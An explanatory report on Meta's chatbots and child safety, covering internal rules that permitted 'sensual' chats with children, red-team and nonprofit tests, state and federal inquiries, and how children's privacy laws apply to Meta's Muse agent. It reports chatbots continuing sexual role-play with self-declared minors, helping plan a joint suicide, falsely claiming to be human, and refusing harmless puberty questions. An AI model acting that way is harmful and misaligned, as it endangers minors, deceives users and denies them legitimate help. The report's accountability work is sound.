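Meta's chatbots were originally more cautious. At Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. They found this much harder with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals, but Meta's was also more boring. According to the Journal's sources, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

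Staff warned that this would let underage users have sexual conversations with the chatbots and let adults have them with characters portrayed as children. Zuckerberg kept pushing, and in late 2024 he asked why the chatbots couldn't draw on a user's profile data or send the first message, as a friend would. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees.

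Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a later Reuters report that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

After a long campaign by staff, Zuckerberg agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teenagers from characters made by users. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta also gave teenage accounts a separate version of Meta AI, which refused to go beyond kissing.

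This second fix depended on the age listed in the account. Meta still offered romantic role-play to adults, and shortly before the article appeared, Meta AI often continued these scenes after the user said they were underage. A fifteen-year-old who had signed up with a false birthday would have had little protection, even if she told the chatbot her real age.

Politicians reacted quickly. On 29 April, senators told Zuckerberg in a letter that this was not "merely an innocent oversight" (US Senate, 2025). On 27 May, attorneys general from 28 states sent Meta six questions, including whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play and whether under-18s could still use it. They set a deadline of 10 June for a reply (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

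The account of the chatbots in the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) letter was based on the newspaper's, so the letter added pressure on Meta but no new evidence. Austin Knudsen of Montana was among the signatories, and his state later demanded Meta's documents about minors and Muse.

### The document that allowed "sensual" chats

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI. If reviewers mark a flirtatious answer to a child as acceptable, a model can learn to give more answers like it.

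The document said a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also allowed a chatbot to admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualized content about children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

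Knutsson, writing for Fox News, published a longer version of Meta's defense. Meta said the policies were separate from hundreds of examples and notes, which reflected "teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios".

The rule allowed one kind of remark about a young child's body and prohibited another, so somebody must have thought about where to draw the line. That makes it unlikely to have been a stray note, although a bad example could slip into a document that long, and the document stated that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal answers. The chief ethicist and the lawyers may have approved the document without reading every example. They would then be less responsible for the wording, but their review would still have failed to catch it.

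Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version of its rules. Meta had admitted a mistake, but outsiders couldn't check what the rules now allowed.

Jeff Horwitz reported both this story and the Journal's, so the two investigations aren't fully independent. But they rest on different evidence, since one tested the chatbots and the other used a document that Meta accepted as its own. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* records that he and a colleague later won a Pulitzer for reporting on Meta, including its willingness to expose children to "AI manipulation".

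### Common Sense Media's assessment

The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Meta AI for a wider range of dangers. Its testers used accounts that listed teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app, and worked through a standard list of sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sex and hate speech. On 28 August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI.

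In some conversations, testers told Meta AI that they were harming themselves and received no crisis resources. The chatbot also helped plan extreme diets and a joint suicide. The Washington Post had recently reported a similar suicide-planning case, in which the chatbot brought the plan up again in later conversations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. The two may well be the same case.

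When testers asked for support with ordinary questions about friendship or growing up, the chatbot often said it couldn't help, yet it continued conversations about harmful behavior. Common Sense Media blamed filters that react to keywords and miss the context. Such a filter may block a harmless question about puberty because it contains a particular word, and let through a worrying question that doesn't.

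AI characters also claimed to be real. One told a tester that it had seen her "in the hallway", as if they went to the same school. A fourteen-year-old probably knows that an AI can't have seen her at school, but a lonely teenager may still enjoy the compliment and return to the chatbot for more.

The assessment's findings about memory are the most relevant to a personal agent. Meta AI kept notes on each user to personalize later chats. One tester said she loved her sister and liked history class, but the notes left this out and were mostly about her weight and her wish to lose more. Meta AI raised the subject again in later conversations. An assistant with a better memory would do more harm in a case like this, unless it could also tell which facts not to bring up.

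The assessment gives many examples but no failure rate, so it is unclear whether Meta AI missed one in three disclosures of self-harm or one in thirty. Even one in thirty would be serious in a product open to 13-year-olds. The organization also noted some strengths, such as the chatbot's affirming answers to questions about sexual orientation and gender identity.

It found that Meta AI filtered sexual content for teenage accounts much better than before, although some explicit role-play still got through. This suggests that Meta's changes after the spring had some effect. The ban on user-made characters seems to have worked less well, because Common Sense Media still listed them among the characters teenagers could reach.

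### Inquiries in August and September 2025

The Reuters report led a Senate subcommittee on crime to investigate Meta. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, asked the company on 15 August for every draft of the rules and for records of who had changed them. Hawley (2025) also requested documents on what Meta's chatbots did "when age is unknown", a question that also matters for Muse's age limit.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, which makes AI companions, over chatbots that posed as therapists. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks in AI therapy* reports that his office issued civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over documents. Paxton was also concerned that the companies logged what children told these chatbots and used it for advertising. Meta replied that it labels its chatbots as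 AI and designs them to direct people to qualified professionals.

Forty-four attorneys general then wrote to Meta and 11 other AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* describes the group as bipartisan and quotes its warning that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". The letter cited Meta's internal document and also described allegations that other companies' chatbots had encouraged suicide and murder.

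On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to explain how they test their chatbots and protect young users. In *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, Lennett (2025) reported that one aim was to learn how companies evaluate the safety of chatbots "when acting as companions".

The FTC used a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Commissioner Holyoak had encouraged the study after reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

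### Evidence from the New Mexico case

New Mexico had sued Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, persuaded a judge to make Meta produce chatbot records as well, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Some of those records became public on 26 January 2026.

They support part of the earlier reporting about Zuckerberg. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) said he had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions. DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster that carried the report, quoted the summary of a February 2024 meeting, according to which he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed".

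In a March 2024 message, one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg also opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, had warned that sexual conversations could become a main use of the chatbots among teenagers, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business site.

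Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Stone said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. That appears to be true, but he could have opposed explicit conversations with minors and still rejected the control that would have let parents prevent them. However, the messages and the meeting summary are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and his own emails might give a different impression.

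The court also heard about internal tests of a Meta chatbot in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified that the chatbot had failed 66.8% of the time in scenarios involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of the time on prompts about suicide and self-harm. These rates are high even for a test designed to provoke failures. Meta said it had halted the product's release because of the results. If so, this is the best evidence in the case that the company's safety reviews could stop a launch.

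Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case, like Meta's multistate settlement that August, was mainly about Meta's social media apps, so the verdict isn't a finding about the chatbots.

### What Meta changed

Meta announced its first broad change on 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters report. It said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway acknowledged that the chatbots could previously discuss all of these topics with teenagers in ways Meta considered appropriate (Zeff, 2025, *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*).

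The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta also blocked teenagers from characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them with ones focused on education and creativity. Otway described these measures as temporary.

In October, Meta said parents would be able to turn off their teenager's private chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. Staff had complained in messages 19 months earlier that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents still wouldn't be able to turn off Meta AI itself, although it was one of the chatbots that had failed the tests.

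The parental controls for AI characters were due in early 2026. On 23 January, Meta instead announced in an update to its October blog post that it would temporarily stop teenagers from using the characters. Fortune (2026) noted that it did so quietly, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin. A spokesperson said Meta was developing new characters and didn't want to build the controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*.

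That is a sensible engineering reason, and the trial may have been a reason too. Either way, the pause protects more teenagers than the planned controls would have, because it doesn't depend on a parent finding the right setting.

In April 2026, Meta began showing parents who use its supervision tools which topics their teenager had asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, but not the conversations (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). A mother might see "Health and Wellbeing" and, under it, "mental health", but she couldn't tell whether her son was in distress or writing an essay about anxiety. Yet if he knew she could read every word, he might stop asking for help. According to Meta's help page, teenagers can see the same list, which shows at most ten topics at a time.

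In July, Meta (2026) added a more direct warning for the most serious cases. If a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, software flags it, a person reviews it, and Meta alerts the supervising parent. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intent is unclear. This will cause some false alarms, but missing a real case would be much worse.

Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians to review Meta AI's answers to hundreds of prompts. One change that resulted was to stop it from ending such conversations too abruptly. This corrects a weakness in the previous year's approach, since a chatbot trained to avoid the subject of suicide may seem to reject a teenager who raises it.

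The topic lists originally covered Meta AI only inside apps such as Instagram. Meta extended them to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Muse had been out for almost a month by then.

### The current rules and the evidence that they work

| Product or situation | Rule for teenagers | What a supervising parent can do |
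|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Available from age 13, with a "13+" content setting by default | See recent topics and choose a stricter setting called Limited Content |
| A chat with Meta AI about suicide or self-harm | Meta AI should direct them to a helpline and a trusted adult | Receive an alert after a person has reviewed the chat |
| AI characters | Unavailable until Meta finishes a new version | Use controls that Meta has promised for the new version |

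Under the 13+ setting, Meta AI shouldn't have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers, or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. Meta based the setting on movie ratings and feedback from parents. It later added a note that the Motion Picture Association, which runs the US rating system, hadn't approved the setting. A rating board can't check every possible chatbot answer in advance the way it can watch a whole film.

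Meta's rules are stricter than OpenAI's in some ways and looser in others. ChatGPT also accepts users from age 13 but requires a parent's consent for those under 18, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Anthropic limits its chatbot, Claude, to adults and disables accounts that seem to belong to minors.

Most of the independent evidence on whether Meta's changes work is about the early ones. Common Sense Media's assessment came out the day before Meta announced its new training rules, and months before the pause and the parental tools. It shows some progress on sexual content, but it is too early to show whether Meta AI now responds better to a teenager in crisis. In its announcements, Meta describes its safeguards but doesn't say how often they fail.

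A useful follow-up would repeat the 2025 tests on new teenage accounts and publish the number of attempts and failures. It would also include some long conversations and use a supervising parent's account to check how many alerts arrive and how long they take.

### What applies to Muse, and what doesn't

The earlier chatbots' sexual role-play is poor evidence about Muse. Meta built its AI characters for companionship and deliberately allowed romance with adults, whereas it markets Muse as an assistant for errands. Meta also allowed teenagers to use the earlier chatbots. The tests took place in 2025, before Meta released the Muse Spark model, so they provide little evidence of how that model would respond to a child.

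Meta's incentives carry over to Muse better, though not completely. Zuckerberg wanted the earlier chatbots to use personal data and to send the first message, and Muse does both. That makes sense for an assistant, which can't warn its user about a canceled flight if it has to wait for a question. Muse's instructions to build a relationship with its user are closer to what he wanted from the companion chatbots. But Muse has no ads, so Meta has less need to keep people chatting.

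The best reason to distrust Meta is probably its record on safety reviews. Meta released its earlier chatbots despite warnings from staff. Several departments approved the rules on "sensual" chats, and Meta removed them only after a journalist called. This history gives parents reason to want outside tests of Muse in addition to Meta's assurance that it is safe. But Meta says it did stop one chatbot after poor test results, and that it held Muse back in April to make it more secure.

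Meta bars minors from Muse, a stricter rule than it had for its earlier chatbots, but its parent alerts can't help minors who get in anyway. If a fifteen-year-old tells Meta AI on Instagram that she wants to hurt herself, Meta can alert a parent who supervises her account. Meta would have no parent on record to alert if she told Muse the same thing from an account that gives her age as 19.

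## What does the law require, and what have regulators done?

No regulator has found that Muse breaks the law, but a group of US states is investigating it, and British regulators questioned Meta before Muse launched in Britain. US law would do little to protect a 15-year-old who joins with a false birthday, and even less to protect a 9-year-old whose mother connects her email. European data protection law covers both children, though no court has decided how it applies to an agent like Muse.

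### The Montana-led investigation

Montana Attorney General Austin Knudsen announced on 23 November 2026 that he was leading a multistate investigation of Muse over consumer protection and data privacy. His office didn't name the other states. It sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which usually comes before any decision to sue. MadRobot reported that Meta has 30 days to respond, which would make its response due around 23 December.

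The demand covers documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data, on minors' use of Muse and on how well its age verification works. It also covers any page "for every person in the user's life", a phrase from Muse's instructions. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reports that this includes profiles of people who don't use Muse.

The same report put Muse at about 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts. Meta's documents could show how many of those accounts belong to minors, but the public may not see the documents soon, because companies' answers to such demands often stay confidential unless a state sues.

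Knudsen called the reports "troubling allegations" and used "if" when describing what Muse might be doing. Some of the allegations are much better supported than others. Meta hasn't disputed that Muse keeps pages about people, but it says many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, such as stray bank balances, were invented text.

The investigators want to know whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure. Such laws generally prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. Meta advertised Muse as "secure" and "private", so internal warnings that it was neither could help the states argue that this advertising was deceptive. Meta could reply that it warned users about mistakes and asked for their permission.

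That reply works less well for people who never saw the warnings. But consumer protection law mainly covers what a company tells and sells to its customers, and a child who appears in someone else's inbox isn't a customer. It is an open question whether the states can use the law to protect that child.

### The August settlement

On 26 August, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. They had accused the company of designing Instagram to be addictive, knowingly exposing young users to serious mental harm and misleading the public about safety.

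The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) puts the settlement at more than $17 billion. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* puts it at up to $17.1 billion, somewhat below the $18 billion in news reports. Colorado expects close to $615 million over nine years, and Maryland expects up to $327 million.

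Meta must make these changes to Instagram and Facebook for children:

- A combined limit of two hours a day, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes.
- No access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year.
- Stronger age checks, parental controls and protection from content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders.
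- Limits on beauty filters and visible "like" counts.

The time limits last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit will fall to 60 minutes on each platform and last for 10 years. An independent auditor and the states will check whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work.

The federal court for the Northern District of California must approve the settlement. Montana is already preparing to spend its share. *Attorney General appoints board of allies to distribute Montana’s Meta money* (Eavis, 2026) reported on 4 December that a new nonprofit would distribute at least $89 million. This suggests the state expects to be paid, but it isn't evidence that the court has approved the deal.

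The duties Colorado lists apply only to Instagram and Facebook, so they don't appear to cover Muse. A fifteen-year-old who had used up her two hours on Instagram could keep talking to Muse, and Muse could send her notifications during class. The settlement might still help indirectly, because if Instagram's better age checks revealed that she was a minor, Meta could choose to close the Muse account linked to her profile.

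About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general joined a bipartisan appeal to Congress for stronger protection of minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. Colorado's Phil Weiser had said the deal went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". Both positions are reasonable, because a settlement can get more out of one company than a trial would, but it binds only that company and usually covers only the products it names. Congress could write a law that also covers Google's agent or agents that don't exist yet.

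### Two children

Suppose Nora, who is 15, opens a Muse account with a false birth date that makes her 19. Ben, who is 9, has no account, but his mother has connected her email to Muse, and her emails mention his school, his asthma and his trouble making friends.

| Law | Nora, who uses Muse | Ben, who appears in his mother's Muse |
|---|---|---|
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | Doesn't protect her, because she is over 12 | Doesn't cover what his mother supplies |
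| Companion chatbot laws in California and New York | May apply, but California's extra protections for minors require Meta to know her age | Don't protect him, because he isn't a user |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Applies, and may require a parent's consent | Applies, and Meta needs a legal reason to use his data |
| EU AI Act | Meta must make clear that Muse is AI | Gives him little unless he talks to Muse |
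| UK children's code | Applies if children are likely to use Muse | Mostly about young users, so he depends on general data protection law |

### COPPA and the toy-like design

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting data from a child that young. The law doesn't cover Nora because she is too old. A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would extend it to teenagers up to 16.

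The experts' complaint that Muse looks like a toy could matter legally, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers whether a service uses animated characters, such as Jolly, when deciding whether it is directed to children. The FTC also considers the service's subject matter, its advertising and evidence about its audience, among other things. But Muse books flights, answers work email and excludes minors, so the FTC would probably conclude that it is for adults. That conclusion would be harder to defend if a survey found many young children using the Muse Charm.

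The FTC amended its COPPA rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rules now treat voiceprints as personal information and require separate parental consent for many disclosures to other companies. They also prohibit companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. If COPPA applied to Muse, Meta would need a written policy on when it deletes children's data. Meta has not announced a fixed period after which it deletes Muse data.

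Ben is young enough for COPPA, but the law covers information collected from children, and Muse gets his from his mother. According to FTC guidance, COPPA doesn't apply to information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults. The source of a fact matters more than how private it is. A children's app would need a parent's consent to collect information about Ben's asthma from him, but COPPA doesn't apply when Muse reads about it in an email from the school nurse to his mother.

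The law is less settled if Ben borrows his mother's phone and tells Muse he's in third grade. A Meta employee who read this would know a child was using the account. If only software processes the message, it's unclear whether Meta "actually knows". Muse might already have a page stating that Ben is nine, but that wouldn't show that he was the one typing. The planned Confidential VM would strengthen Meta's argument that it didn't know.

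Some state laws protect older children too. Texas's SCOPE Act limits what companies can do with minors' data and requires them to give parents tools to manage privacy settings, according to Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims*. But the act is aimed mainly at services where users interact with one another, so it may not cover an agent that works for one person.

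### Is Muse a companion chatbot?

California and New York passed laws on AI companions in 2025, after reports that chatbots had discussed suicide with teenagers. Whether these laws cover Muse depends on their definitions, which lawmakers wrote mainly for companion apps.

California's law covers AI that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Muse remembers what its user said last month and has instructions to strengthen the relationship. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people also talk to Muse about their lives. It also exempts voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship, but the Muse Charm would have trouble qualifying because it connects its owner to the same Muse with the same memory.

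Meta has a better argument in New York. The state's definition requires several traits together, including that the AI asks emotional questions without being prompted. It also excludes systems that companies design and market mainly to make people more efficient, which "productivity assistant" nearly describes. But the instruction telling Muse "You are becoming someone" would help a regulator challenge Meta's use of that exemption.

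If the laws do apply, Nora would get some protection even though she lied about her age. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. California has further rules for users the company knows are minors. At least every three hours, the company must remind them that they are talking to AI and should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Meta thinks Nora is 19, so she wouldn't get the reminders.

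California also lets people sue over injuries caused by violations, so a court could decide whether Muse counts as a companion. Neither law would help Ben, who may never talk to Muse.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person in the EU, whoever supplied it. A company needs a legal basis to use that information. One possible basis is consent, and another is the company's legitimate interests, provided that the person's own interests don't outweigh them. Companies must take particular care when that person is a child.

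If Meta relied on Nora's consent, whether she could give it herself would depend on where she lived. The GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to online services at 16 but lets countries set it as low as 13. At fifteen, Nora would need a parent's consent in Germany or Ireland, but not in France, where the age is 15. If Meta relied on its contract with her instead, national laws on whether a fifteen-year-old can make such a contract would apply. Her false birthday helps Meta's defense, but the company must still design a reasonable age check.

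Unlike COPPA, the GDPR protects Ben's information. His mother can keep notes about him without having to comply with the regulation, because it exempts purely personal and household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for those activities. Meta would therefore need a legal basis for processing his information, and a stronger one for processing information about his asthma, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Companies usually rely on explicit consent for health data, but Meta has never dealt with Ben or asked his parents to consent on his behalf.

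Meta could argue that it only processes the data on his mother's instructions, like a company that stores her files, and that most of the duties are therefore not its own. That defense would be plausible for a stored email but weaker for a page that Muse writes under Meta's instructions. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, lists uncertainty over which of the companies behind an agent is responsible as one of the new risks of these products. It also says that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy.

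How much personal data Muse may collect is also unsettled. British law, which closely follows the GDPR here, limits collection to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The law firm Covington & Burling explains on its blog, Inside Privacy, that necessity is harder to judge when an agent has an almost endless range of uses, because the company is under pressure to describe its purposes broadly. Planning a hiking trip may require knowing about Ben's asthma, but it's difficult to see why Muse would need to know that he has trouble making friends, unless the purpose is as broad as "helping his mother".

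### The AI Act and Muse's voice

The EU's AI Act does less to protect either child. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design conversational AI so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Muse's instruction never to call itself "AI" aloud probably doesn't violate this rule when the listener is an adult who installed an app advertised as an AI agent. It is less clear whether the rule is met when a child overhears Muse, though Meta could answer that it doesn't intend Muse for children. The European version may also have different instructions, since TIME did its review two months before the EU launch.

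The act also bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Nudging Nora to buy running shoes at 10 p.m. would not come close to violating this ban, but an agent that learned she was lonely and used that to push her into something dangerous might violate it. No evidence shows that Muse has done anything similar.

### Britain's children's code

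The UK children's code, which the ICO enforces through data protection law, comes closest to addressing the experts' argument about the adult label. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those not made for children, so an "18+" label alone doesn't exempt a product. If significant numbers of minors use an adult service, the ICO expects the company either to keep them out effectively or to follow the code.

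Following the code would change Muse a lot. The code calls for high privacy settings by default, collecting no more data than the service needs, and keeping profiling off unless there is a compelling reason. Without profiling, Muse would lose much of what Meta advertises, so Meta has a strong reason to make its age checks work in Britain. How much the code would affect Muse depends on the share of users who are minors, which nobody has published.

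In London, Nora could consent to the use of her data without a parent, because the UK sets the age for this consent at 13. Under the code, she would still be a child until she turned 18.

### What British regulators have done

The ICO published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) on 24 November, the day Muse launched in Britain. The statement disclosed that the regulator had spoken to Meta before the launch and told it that "users and the wider public", which includes people like Ben, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the product and receive reports on it.

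A voluntary scheme lets the ICO see problems early, without waiting for complaints, but Meta could presumably leave it, and the ICO hasn't published what the reports must contain. The statement doesn't mention children or age checks. The ICO has recently got results through talks. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten AI developers had changed their data practices by October. Richard Nevinson of the ICO warned then that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

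The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also held talks with Meta before the launch. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised its terms of use during those talks, but the CMA didn't disclose which clauses changed. The clause that held users responsible for what their agent does would have been an obvious one to discuss, but nobody has confirmed that it changed.

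The CMA (2026) stressed that companies must not mislead consumers or leave out key information, and that their terms must be fair. For a parent, key information might include the fact that Meta can technically look inside the Secure VM. The CMA, the ICO and two other regulators had written to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November.

The Financial Conduct Authority warned technology companies to check whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice or payments. This warning concerns family finances more than child safety. A company can't avoid the rules by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

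### What changed before the EU launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads GDPR supervision of Meta and many other large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2022, it fined Meta €405 million over Instagram's handling of teenagers' data.

On 4 December, three days before Muse reached the EU, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) described talks with several unnamed companies. Some had planned to train AI models on data that their agents drew from private messages. The regulator told them this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to.

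The statement directly addresses people whose messages reach an agent through somebody else's account. The Data Protection Commission pointed out that these people probably don't know the agent exists. Ben's school nurse is in this position when she writes to his mother. But the commitments are about training, so they don't settle whether an agent may read the nurse's email or write a page about Ben from it. Several companies have also committed not to train on sensitive information such as health data. The regulator is still looking at other issues with agents.

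Meta already does not train on interactions that contain private messages. If Meta was one of the unnamed companies, the Irish regulator may deserve some of the credit. The December statement doesn't discuss children, but *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission's September report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has a section on them.

Meta made modest visible changes for the EU. GeekRadar describes separate controls for European users over access, training and approvals, but these resemble the choices Americans already had. The age limit stayed at 18.

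If the family lived in the EU, Ben's father could use the GDPR to ask Meta for a copy of everything Muse holds about his son, and to ask Meta to delete it. Meta would normally have a month to answer, or up to three for a complicated request. It would have to decide whether his wife or Meta controls a page in her Muse, and its answer would give the Irish regulator a specific case to rule on.
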